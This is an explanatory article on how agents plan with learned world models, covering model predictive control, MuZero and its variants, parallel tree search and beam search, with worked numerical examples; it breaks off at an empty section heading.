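# Planning with learned world models: search, gradient optimisation and policies distilled from search

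## The parts of a learned planner

A learned planner predicts where its possible actions would lead and takes those with the best predicted outcome. The learned part is the predictor, a neural network trained on records of how the world responded to earlier actions. Engineers planned with models long before such networks existed, but they derived those models by hand from mechanics and knowledge of the particular machine. Replacing that derivation with a trained network makes it easier to plan with things that are hard to describe in equations, such as a rope, a heap of grains or a camera image, but it also introduces unintended errors.

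### A robot, a block and a photograph

Researchers often test planners on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a table until the scene matches a photograph. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which a round pusher moves the block on a table of 512 by 512 pixels, and a trial succeeds when the block covers more than 95% of the goal region.

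The *state* is the information about the scene that affects what happens next. Here six numbers are enough: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's, and the sine and cosine of the block's angle. An *action* is what the robot chooses at one time step. Here it chooses a point for the pusher to head towards, ten times a second. A *reward* is a number that scores a step, for instance one point for each centimetre of progress. A *policy* is a network that maps the state directly to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If the pusher is to the left of the block and the goal is to the right, a good policy outputs "move right" without predicting the consequences. A *value function* is a network that estimates the total future reward from a state. A state in which the block is one push short of its goal has a high value even if the robot has earned no reward yet.

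The *world model* takes a state and an action and returns the predicted next state, sometimes with a predicted reward. A real robot seldom has six clean numbers to give it. It has a camera, so a second network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector of features, the *latent state*. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, write this as

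$$z_t = \Phi(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\Phi$ the encoder, $a_t$ the action and $f$ the world model. The hat marks a prediction. The photograph of the goal goes through the same encoder and becomes a vector too, which makes it comparable with anything the model predicts.

In a *rollout*, the model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction as its input for predicting the state after the next action, repeating this along a sequence of actions. A plan's *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps it covers. Only the first state in a rollout comes from the camera, so an error at step one is part of the input at step two. A model trained only on single steps has not been trained on inputs that contain its own errors. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained a model on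 its own outputs over five steps instead of one. The model could then reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones up to ten steps from the target, instead of five. Training over up to twenty steps did not extend this range further.

### Two ways to state the problem

If the task comes with rewards, the planner looks for the actions that solve

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k \; + \; \gamma^H V(\hat z_H).$$

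Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $V$ is the value function, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The last term estimates the rewards beyond the horizon, and it can change which plan scores higher. Suppose the pusher is on the wrong side of the block, $H$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Plan A nudges the block sideways, earns 1 at every step and ends in an awkward position with a value of 2. Plan B spends all three steps driving round the block, earns nothing and ends in a position with a value of 8. Plan A scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 2, about 4.2, and plan B scores 0.729 × 8, about 5.8. Without the final value, plan A would score about 2.7 and plan B would score 0.

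If the task comes as a photograph, the planner minimises a distance:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

Distance-based scoring has many variants. Agrawal and colleagues also count the distances of intermediate states from the goal, with weights that differ by task, and Alrasheed and colleagues score a plan by how close it comes to the goal at any step. Scoring by distance is attractive because nobody has to design a reward, and the same model works with any goal photograph.

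Formally, this is the reward problem with every reward set to zero and the negative distance to the goal in place of $V$. The weakness is that distance measures how near the goal looks, while a value function should measure how much can still be gained. Moving around the block takes the pusher away from its place in the photograph, so a short-sighted planner that minimises distance tends to reject the detour it needs. Better prediction does not solve this. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and planned five steps ahead on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks. Success was 92% when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model and a picture of the finished task as the goal, five-step rollouts succeeded in 30% of episodes, and thirty-step rollouts using the same amount of computation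 succeeded in 47%. With intermediate targets five steps ahead, success was 76%, but those targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a deployed robot would not have.

Both formulas score a plan using only the model's predictions. A search can therefore choose an adversarial plan, one that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when the robot executes it.

### Planning again from the new state

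Most planners plan $H$ steps, execute only the first one or few, observe the result, and plan again from there. Control engineers call this *model predictive control* (MPC). A less careful planner could compute its whole sequence once and execute it without observing the results along the way.

Replanning from a fresh observation helps because errors build up over a rollout. The pusher model in Zhang and colleagues' pilot run was off by 1.73 pixels after one step, and their planner rolled it out for twelve. If every step added the same error in the same direction, the last predicted position would be about 21 pixels out. The errors may instead partly cancel, or grow faster once the rollout drifts into situations the model has never seen. A fresh observation lets the next rollout start from the block's real position, so the error in one plan does not carry over into the next, although no single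 rollout becomes more accurate.

The measured gains from replanning vary. Zhang and colleagues' planner solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned at every fourth step. Alrasheed and colleagues compared MPC with a planner that received only the first image and then planned from its own predictions. MPC raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. Feedback evidently helps more when the rollout is long enough to reach the goal.

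Error correction does not explain all of this, because replanning more often also means searching more often. When Zhang and colleagues kept the four-step schedule but gave each plan eight rounds of search instead of two, to equalise the computation per step, success recovered to 34.2 of 64. They had not planned that comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution. But a planner that used the exact simulator as its model, and so had no prediction error to correct, lost about as many tasks as the learned one when it went from replanning every step to every fourth step. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that whether one large search or repeated small ones work better depends on the task. On PushT, one large search succeeded in 67.4% of episodes, against 36.1% for repeated small ones. In a maze, the repeated small searches succeeded more often, 89.6%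 to 77.1%, although they evaluated about a fifth as many action sequences.

Replanning also doesn't correct for a model that is wrong in the same way every time, at least on a task like this one. When Zhang and colleagues made the simulated table more slippery than in training, the learned planner fell to between 4 and 23 successes, even when it replanned at every step. The planner with the exact simulator still had 44 to 56. Such errors do less harm on easier tasks. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) found that MPC quickly compensated for a systematic bias in the model when a two-jointed arm had to reach a point.

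Planning with Zhang and colleagues' small model took about 19 milliseconds per plan on a laptop, well under the tenth of a second between actions. *WorldPlanner* (2025), which runs a tree search over predicted images for the same kind of task, needed up to five minutes on average for one plan. It therefore searches once, then uses an MPC controller that needs less computation to follow the resulting plan.

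### What the model learns to predict

A world model's usefulness depends a good deal on what it is trained to predict. The most literal target is the next observation. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts the measured position of pusher and block, which takes little computation because the state is so small. With camera images, the model must predict every pixel of the next frame, including the grain of the table, though choosing an action seldom requires all that detail. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, also point out that when several futures are possible, a network that must give one answer learns to give their average, which in an image is a blur.

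The model can predict the next latent state instead. Agrawal and colleagues train theirs to minimise

$$\lVert f(\Phi(o_t), a_t) - \Phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

the squared gap between the predicted features and the features of the image that really came next. This has a trap in it. If training may adjust the encoder as well as the model, the two can reach zero error by mapping every image to the same vector, a perfect prediction of nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Agrawal and colleagues avoid it by leaving a ready-made image encoder fixed, and other designs add a penalty that keeps the features spread out.

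The simplest option is to train the model to predict only rewards, values and the policy's choices, and not the future scene. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does this. Its hidden states need not correspond to anything visible, as long as the search gets the right predictions from them. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) also trained the model to reconstruct observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the system's behaviour barely changed. The missing detail therefore seems to matter little when the rewards are fixed, but it could matter a lot for the robot with the photograph, because the model can be trained this way without learning to keep track of a block that has never affected the reward.

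### Planning to act and planning to train

So far, the planner has run while the robot waits for its next action. Hamrick and colleagues call this *decision-time planning*, and MPC is their standard example. A model can also generate simulated experience for training a policy when no decision is pending, which is called *background planning*. The classic example is Dyna, an algorithm in which a learner trains on transitions simulated by its own model.

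The difference between planning in advance and planning at decision time matters when the robot meets a new situation. After a night of practice on imagined pushes, its policy can pick each action in one pass through a network. But if the block is in a corner that the practice never covered, the policy may well choose badly, with no step at which the mistake could be detected. A decision-time planner at least computes what each push would do there, though it has to repeat this computation at every step. Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time planning may fall short where rewards are rare or the strategy is long, as in Go. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reports that it is most effective when the policy or value function is still poor and the model is accurate.

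Many systems do both. They run the slow search, train a policy to reproduce its choices (*distillation*), and may then use that policy to choose which actions the next search considers first (a *policy prior*). Repeating these steps is called expert iteration.

### System 1, System 2 and LeCun's two modes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a division of human thought into System 1, which is fast and instinctive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AI researchers have repeatedly compared a policy to System 1 and search to System 2. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) adds that System 2 depends on System 1, because reasoning takes too much computation without something to guide it. *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that System 1 also depends on System 2, which generates the examples that train it.

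Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, built a design around this exchange in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His slides for a talk from the same spring, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), describe its two modes. In Mode-1, the encoder produces a state and a policy module computes an action from it, with no search. In Mode-2, an "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower a predicted cost, using gradient descent, tree search or some other method. The actor then sends the first action or first few to be executed, which LeCun describes as akin to MPC. The cost has a hard-wired part and a trained "critic" that predicts the hard-wired part's future values, in effect a value function with the sign reversed.

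LeCun calls the link between the modes compiling. The system runs Mode-2 to find good actions, which become training targets for the policy module. The trained module can then act alone in Mode-1 or give Mode-2 a better starting sequence. All this was a proposal, and LeCun listed learning the world model from observation and handling uncertainty in its predictions among the obstacles. His April 2026 slides (LeCun, 2026) still centre on search through a world model, with "guardrail" objectives for safety constraints alongside the task objective.

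The System 1 and System 2 analogy captures a difference in the amount of computation. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes Kahneman's distinction as one fast parallel pass against slow inference in many steps. A policy network runs once per action, while Zhang and colleagues' planner makes 2,304 one-step predictions per plan (3 networks × 32 candidate sequences × 12 steps × 2 rounds of search). This difference is not evidence that either process works like human thought. Kahneman's System 1 is emotional as well as fast, and a policy network can be fast without being emotional. The labels also vary between fields. In robotics, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) uses System 2 to mean a large language or vision-language model that picks the next subgoal, and System 1 to mean the learned policy that carries it out. Here, System 2 means the search and System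 1 means the policy.

### Four ways to choose the actions

Neither planning formula includes a method for finding the best action sequence. With ten possible actions and a horizon of ten, there are ten billion sequences, and a pusher that can head for any point on the table has infinitely many. Planners use four main methods, and the choice depends largely on the kind of action and what the model can supply.

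| Method | Actions it suits | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search: grow a tree of imagined actions and spend more simulations on promising branches | A limited set of separate choices, such as moves in a board game | The next state for any state and action, with rewards or values to compare branches; a policy prior helps greatly |
| Beam search: extend a fixed number of the best partial sequences step by step | Separate choices, in longer sequences | The next state, and a score that is meaningful for unfinished sequences |
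| Sampling (CEM, MPPI): try many whole sequences and shift towards the better ones | Continuous commands with few dimensions, such as a target point | Only a score for each complete rollout, but cheap rollouts in large numbers |
| Gradient descent: adjust one sequence in the direction that improves the predicted outcome | Continuous commands, including those with many dimensions, such as all the joints of a body | A differentiable model and objective, with gradients that point towards plans that really work |

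## Tree search with a learned model

A planner with a limited number of discrete actions can arrange possible futures as a tree. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and every other node is the state the model predicts after the actions leading to it. Go allows up to 362 actions per turn, which gives about 131,000 two-action sequences, so *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds only a small part of the tree, normally adding one node per *simulation*. The results of earlier simulations determine where the next one goes.

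AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, and AlphaZero, its successor for Go, chess and shogi, searched with the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules with a learned model. AlphaZero needed the rules to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero predicts the next position with a network. It looks up the legal moves only at the root, where the real game supplies them. Deeper in the tree, it relies on a policy that has learned to give illegal moves very little probability. It also has no test for the end of a game, so a simulation can continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

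### One decision in MuZero

MuZero has three networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The encoder $h$ receives the last eight board positions in Go, or the last 32 frames and accompanying actions in Atari games. The world model $g$ predicts a reward $r$ and the next latent state $s$, and $f$ outputs a value $v$ and the policy's probabilities $p$ from any latent state. The superscripts are the number of imagined steps.

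Suppose it is MuZero's turn to move. It encodes the observation, which gives the root of the tree, and runs $f$ to get the policy's probabilities there. Then it repeats four steps until it has used up its simulations:

1. Select. Starting at the root, follow the action with the highest score (the formula comes below) from node to node, until the path reaches an action that no simulation has yet tried from that node.
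2. Expand. Run $g$ on that action and add the predicted latent state to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluate. Run $f$ on the new node. Its value stands in for everything that would happen afterwards, so the simulation doesn't have to play on to the end of the game. Its probabilities become the priors for the actions there.
4. Back up. Return to the root along the same path and update two numbers for each action on it: the visit count $N$ and the average result $Q$.

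For the last step, suppose a path has two actions with predicted rewards of 1 and 0, the new node is worth 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The second action's result is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the first action's is 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. If one earlier simulation had given the first action 3.05, its $Q$ is now the average of the two results, 4.05. In a two-player game, the sign of the value also flips at each level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

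MuZero then acts on the visit counts at the root. It draws its move with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the most visited action dominates. For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.25 over the course of training. Visit counts are a safer guide than $Q$, because an action can have the highest $Q$ on the strength of a single flattering evaluation. Since it searches again after every move, MuZero is a form of MPC.

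### The selection rule

The score in the first step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that took action $a$ from this node. $P(a)$ is the policy prior, the probability that the policy network gave $a$ before any search. $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, $\sum_b N(b)$ is the total number of visits to all actions at the node, and $c$ is the exploration constant.

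Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for actions that the search has visited little relative to their priors. Each visit to an action increases the denominator and shrinks that action's bonus. Visits to other actions increase the numerator and slowly raise the bonus again. The visits therefore follow the prior early in the search and depend more on $Q$ later.

The two parts need to be on the same scale. Values in board games can lie between 0 and 1, but Atari scores can run into the thousands, so MuZero uses the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far to rescale $Q$ to between 0 and 1. Its $c$ also grows slowly with the logarithm of the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

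### Eight simulations by hand

In this example, the root has three actions, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, every visit to A returns a value of 0.2, every visit to B returns 0.5 and every visit to C returns 0.4. An unvisited action has a $Q$ of 0, and $c$ is 1.25. Before the first simulation all three scores are 0, and the tie goes to the action with the highest prior.

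| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.125 | A |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.530 | 0.177 | A |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.650 | 0.217 | B |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.875 | 0.250 | B |
| 6 | 0.619 | 0.780 | 0.280 | B |
| 7 | 0.659 | 0.730 | 0.306 | B |
| 8 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.331 | B |

In the fourth row, for instance, A has three visits and scores 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √3 / 4, about 0.525. B has none and scores 1.25 × 0.3 × √3, about 0.650.

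The final counts are 3, 5 and 0. MuZero would play B with probability 62.5% at $T$ = 1 and about 89% at $T$ = 0.25. The search has corrected the policy, which gave A the highest probability.

C is also better than A, but the search never tries it because its prior is low. This does no harm here because B is the best action, but the search would have made the same eight visits even if C had been worth 1. If the search continued, it would first visit C in simulation 25.

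### What MuZero trains its model to do

MuZero trains all three networks together on recorded play. It takes a stretch of a game, encodes the first observation, and rolls the model out for five steps along the actions that were really played. At each step it compares three predictions with what it knows from the record:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big].$$

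Here $u$ is the observed reward and $\pi$ is the set of visit proportions from the search at that moment. In board games $z$ is the final result. In Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The full loss also has a small penalty on large network weights, but no term for predicting the scene.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network per evaluation. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous system, which used no model, in 42 of them. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method that needs no search, it improved more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suspect that the search gives a stronger learning signal.

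### Simulations, depth and trust in the prior

MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Whether more would help depends on the task. In Go, the trained system kept getting stronger as Schrittwieser and colleagues raised its search time from 0.1 to 10 seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Atari games, scores rose only up to about 100 simulations and then fell slightly, presumably because the model was less accurate there. It is therefore useful to plot a system's score against the number of simulations before increasing that number.

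Each simulation changes the scores that the next one needs, so simulations have to run one after another, which takes time. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) measured 98 milliseconds for 256 simulations of Othello on a desktop computer and 790 milliseconds for 2,048. A robot that acts ten times a second would barely have time for the smaller search, even with a network as small as theirs.

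MuZero's priors and value estimates determine how deep it searches, because it has no depth setting. They concentrate the simulations on a few lines of play, so the tree grows deep along those lines. If 800 simulations were spread evenly from an empty Go board, they would cover every first move but only a few hundred of the roughly 131,000 two-move sequences. Training compares the model's predictions with real games only up to five steps ahead. The tree can grow deeper than that, and the search then relies on predictions of a kind that training never checked.

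The name "exploration constant" is a little misleading because $c$ multiplies the prior, so raising it also makes the search follow the prior more closely. With $c$ = 5, the eight simulations in the example give visits of 5, 3 and 0. A, the worst action, now gets the most visits, and C is never tried. With $c$ = 0.1, the bonus is too small for any action to overtake A, and the visits are 8, 0 and 0.

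The initial $Q$ of unvisited actions also matters. Zero is pessimistic when all the real values are positive. In the example, the average value under the policy is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31. If unvisited actions start at 0.31, C gets its first visit in simulation 11 rather than 25, which is still too late for a planner limited to eight simulations.

### When there are few simulations

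In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) require the action chosen by search to be worth at least as much, on average, as one drawn directly from the policy. Common shortcuts do not guarantee this. In their counterexample, three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Drawing from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to test the two most probable actions gives 0, because it never tests the third. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training so that it sometimes tries less probable actions, but the noise can also make a good policy worse.

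Their alternative, Gumbel MuZero, draws the candidates at random in a particular way. It adds a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's prior. Taking the action with the highest sum is then equivalent to drawing one action from the policy, and taking the $m$ highest is equivalent to drawing $m$ different ones. After evaluating them, the search picks the candidate with the highest

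$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(Q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. The guarantee follows from using the same random numbers twice. Without the last term, the winner would be an ordinary draw from the policy. Adding the last term can only change the winner to an action with a higher $Q$. In the counterexample, two draws include the good action about 49% of the time, so the average result rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.49. In the case of A, B and C, two draws would include C in about 29% of searches, and with eight simulations Gumbel MuZero could simply try all three.

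When there are more simulations than candidate actions, the search divides the simulations by *sequential halving*, which drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of 50. All 16 candidates get about three visits each, the best eight get about six more, the best four about twelve more, and the last two 25 more. This suits the root, where only the final choice matters, not how many poor actions the search tried first.

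On a 9 × 9 Go board, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two simulations per move, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. On the full board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. The guarantee assumes that the search evaluates its candidates correctly, which it may not do with a learned value function. Danihelka and colleagues found that the system played the Atari game Beam Rider worse when they gave $Q$ too much weight relative to the prior. Outside games, *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses the method to solve integer optimisation problems, where a solver may have many more options than it can simulate.

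### When the outcome depends on chance

MuZero's model predicts exactly one next state for each action. This works for chess but not for dice games, or for pushing a block that sometimes catches on the table. Suppose a push leaves the block in a good position worth 1 four times out of five, and otherwise sends it off the table, worth −4. The push is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0 on average, but a model that predicts only the usual outcome makes it look worth 1.

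*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) introduces Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition into two steps. The model first predicts an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls. The model then predicts the probabilities of a set of chance outcomes, each leading to its own next state. The tree therefore alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At decision nodes, the search selects an action by score, as before. At chance nodes, it samples an outcome from the predicted probabilities, so bad outcomes count in proportion to how likely they are.

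Stochastic MuZero learns to model chance events, such as dice rolls, without being told what they are. During training, an encoder assigns each observed outcome one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is. It ended up using 21 codes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go. Stochastic MuZero beat the best earlier programs at the puzzle game 2048, although those programs used the game's real simulator. At backgammon, it outplayed the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon with a much smaller search than that program's several million positions per move.

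### When the actions are continuous

A tree can't have a branch for every point on a table. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, draw $K$ actions at each node and search as if no others existed. Their system, Sampled MuZero, needs one correction to the selection rule. If the search draws its candidates from the policy, popular regions of the table already supply more of them. Giving each of those candidates a high prior as well would count their popularity twice. Sampled MuZero therefore replaces the prior $\pi$ with

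$$\hat\pi(a) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\,\pi(a),$$

where $\beta$ is the distribution that the candidates come from and $\hat\beta$ is each candidate's share of the sample. When $\beta$ is the policy itself, the two cancel, and 20 different candidates get a prior of 1/20 each. Hubert and colleagues show that the result approaches that of a full search as $K$ grows. They also tried the method on Go, where performance stayed high although the search considered only a small fraction of the moves.

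The policy that supplies the candidates is usually a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a width for each joint. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) argues that this shape works poorly with search. If one direction looks better than the other, the best of eight draws lies on average about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. Training the policy to make that action more probable moves the mean towards it, but also widens the curve, because widening raises the probability of any point more than one standard deviation away. The policy then stays noisy even when it has little left to explore.

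The proposed alternative divides each joint's range into 31 bins and learns a separate probability for each bin. The search draws eight candidates, runs 16 simulations, shifts the probabilities towards the best candidate, and repeats this once with that candidate still included. The method scored 613 on a task where a simulated dog has to run, against 406 for the same underlying system with a Gaussian policy. Part of such a gain could come from the second round of search, but a Gaussian policy given the same number of candidates, simulations and rounds still scored about 140 to 150 points lower on three humanoid tasks. Four rounds were no better than two, and the method scored lower than its strongest competitor at crawling, sitting and balancing. Because it chooses each joint's bin separately, it may also produce poor candidates when the joints' movements have to be coordinated.

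### Searching in parallel

Graphics processors are fast when they evaluate many states at once, but ordinary MCTS doesn't allow this when it searches from a single state. Frankston and Howard replace the step-by-step selection rule with a search that divides its simulations among the actions in proportion to their priors, does the same at every node below, and evaluates each level of the tree in one batch. Values then pass upwards from the leaves, and at each node the search shifts probability towards the better actions. With eight simulations, one goes to the root and seven are divided among the actions. Action C, with a prior of 0.1, has a share of 0.7 simulations, so it gets a visit in 70% of searches.

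A search of 2,048 simulations in Othello took 14 milliseconds in parallel instead of 790. The resulting tree is worse because the simulations can't use the results of earlier ones. With 256 simulations each, the parallel search lost to MCTS by an average of 4 discs over 64 games. With 512 simulations against 256 for MCTS, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still used less than a tenth of the time per game. These experiments used the exact rules of Othello. The method should also work with MuZero's latent states, but Frankston and Howard did not test this.

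*Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) starts from sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a group of *particles* forward together, each representing one imagined run. At every step, each particle draws an action from the policy. The algorithm gives more weight to particles whose actions look better than expected under the policy, and periodically redraws the group, duplicating heavily weighted particles and dropping others. All the particles can move in parallel. However, after enough redraws, every remaining particle descends from the same first action, so searching deeper can no longer change the decision. The estimates also get noisier with depth.

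The algorithm keeps a running average of the results for each first action, so it retains this information after the particles that produced it are discarded. It also searches from each first action separately, using sequential halving. For example, with four particles, a depth budget of six and four candidate actions, each candidate gets one particle for three steps in the first round. In the second round, the better two candidates get two particles each for another three steps. The total is 24 model steps, the same as a single search of depth six with four particles.

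Oren and colleagues compared the methods on puzzles such as Snake and Rubik's Cube and on simulated walking robots. Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo performed best at a search depth of six and worse at greater depths, while the new algorithm kept improving. The new algorithm matched or beat Gumbel search with 24 simulations in every environment except Rubik's Cube, where it caught up only by the end of training. All of these agents searched with the true dynamics of the environment. With a learned model, searching deeper would also add prediction error, so the benefit may well be smaller.

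### Tree search with camera images

*WorldPlanner* uses tree search to control a real seven-jointed robot arm as it pushes a T-shaped block. An operator recorded training data by steering the arm for about four hours without a set task. The researchers used these recordings to train a world model that generates the next camera image from recent images and actions, and a sampler that generates actions like those in the recordings. Training the world model took about three days on one graphics card.

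Each branch of the tree is a short burst of movement instead of a single action, which lets the search cover plans of 80 to 300 steps. The sampler proposes a handful of bursts at each node, and its preferences enter the search only through these proposals. The selection rule has no prior:

$$\frac{V_{\text{total}}}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of a node's results, $n$ its visits and $N$ the visits to its parent. A movement that the operator never made is therefore unlikely to appear in the tree at all. In the three-action example this kind of blindness was a defect. Here it is deliberate, because the world model's predictions are least reliable for movements missing from its training data.

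WorldPlanner also evaluates each new node without a value network, by simulating several longer rollouts from it and keeping the best score. Because the world model is random, the best score can reflect a lucky prediction as well as good actions. Stochastic MuZero's chance nodes avoid this confusion.

The researchers tested the planner from 100 starting positions. It brought the T to within 2.5 centimetres of its target in 69% of cases with a learned reward, and in 52% with a reward computed from the block's position. A diffusion policy trained to imitate fewer than 100 human demonstrations did so in 49%. At a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the figures were 97%, 91% and 88%. But all the trials took place inside the same world model used for the search, so a plan that exploited an error in the model would have counted as a success.

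On the real arm, the MPC controller that follows the plan spends a couple of seconds computing each 0.4 seconds of movement, and it reruns the tree search if the block strays too far from the predicted images. The paper shows this working from three starting positions but gives no success rate.

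## Beam search and sampled action sequences

MCTS keeps its whole tree and can return to any branch. Other planners keep only a limited set of good candidates. Beam search builds its candidates one action at a time, while CEM and MPPI sample complete action sequences and then sample again near the better ones. All three can score many candidates in one batch, which ordinary MCTS can't.

### Extend, score and prune

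At every step of the plan, beam search extends each sequence in its current set, the *beam*, by one action, trying every possible action or a sample of them. It then scores the longer sequences and keeps the best $B$, where $B$ is the beam width.

Suppose the pusher can push the block, move left or move right, and the plan has two steps. The model predicts these rewards:

| First action | Reward | Best second action | Reward | Total |
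|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2 | Push | 1 | 3 |
| Left | 1 | Push | 4 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | Push | 3 | 3 |

With a beam width of one, the search keeps only "push" after the first step, because 2 is the highest reward so far. The best plan it can then find is worth 3. With a width of two, it keeps "push" and "left", extends both, and finds "left, push", which is worth 5. The narrow search needs 6 model predictions, the wider one needs 9, and trying every sequence would take 12. The difference grows quickly with plan length. With ten actions and a horizon of ten, a beam of 64 needs at most 6,400 predictions, while there are ten billion possible sequences.

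A more accurate score can make a wider beam unnecessary. If a value function had correctly estimated that 4 more points were available after "left" and only 1 after "push", a beam of width one would have kept "left". Without such an estimate, beam search tends to permanently discard plans that earn few points at first.

### Ranking by likelihood or by return

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, used beam search, a method from language processing, to control simulated robots. Their Trajectory Transformer treats a recorded run like text. It divides the range of each state variable, each action variable and the reward into intervals, so that every number becomes a token, the unit a language model processes. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict each token from the ones before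 it. The trained network is both a world model and a policy, because it predicts what happens next and which action the recorded robot would take.

The choice of score determines what beam search does with this model. If it ranks sequences by their probability,

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token, it finds the most typical continuation and so imitates the data. If it ranks them by predicted return, it plans. Suppose 90% of the recorded runs push the block from the left and earn 5 points, and 10% push it from above and earn 9. Ranking by probability selects the push from the left, and ranking by return selects the push from above.

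Janner and colleagues still use probability to generate the candidates. An inner beam search proposes likely transitions, each with a state, action and reward, and an outer search keeps the sequences with the highest total reward. To avoid short-sighted choices, the model also predicts the *reward-to-go*, the sum of all later rewards in the recorded run. This prediction is used as a rough value function, but it estimates how well the recorded policy would have continued, and the planner may do better.

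When the recordings came from an expert, imitating them by ranking sequences by likelihood was enough to reach 104% and 109% of the expert's score on two walking tasks. On nine datasets of mixed or mediocre quality, ranking by return averaged 78.9 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while a network trained to copy the recorded actions averaged 47.7. The best earlier method in Janner and colleagues' comparison did not plan and averaged 77.6, so ranking by return matched it without clearly beating it.

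Beam search did better in mazes where the only reward is at the exit. The reward-to-go carries too little information in these mazes, so Janner and colleagues replaced it with a value function from another method. Beam search with this value function scored 84.0 on average, compared with 63.2 for the policy that the other method derived from the same function. The main drawback was that choosing one action could take several seconds.

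### Planning in learned latent actions

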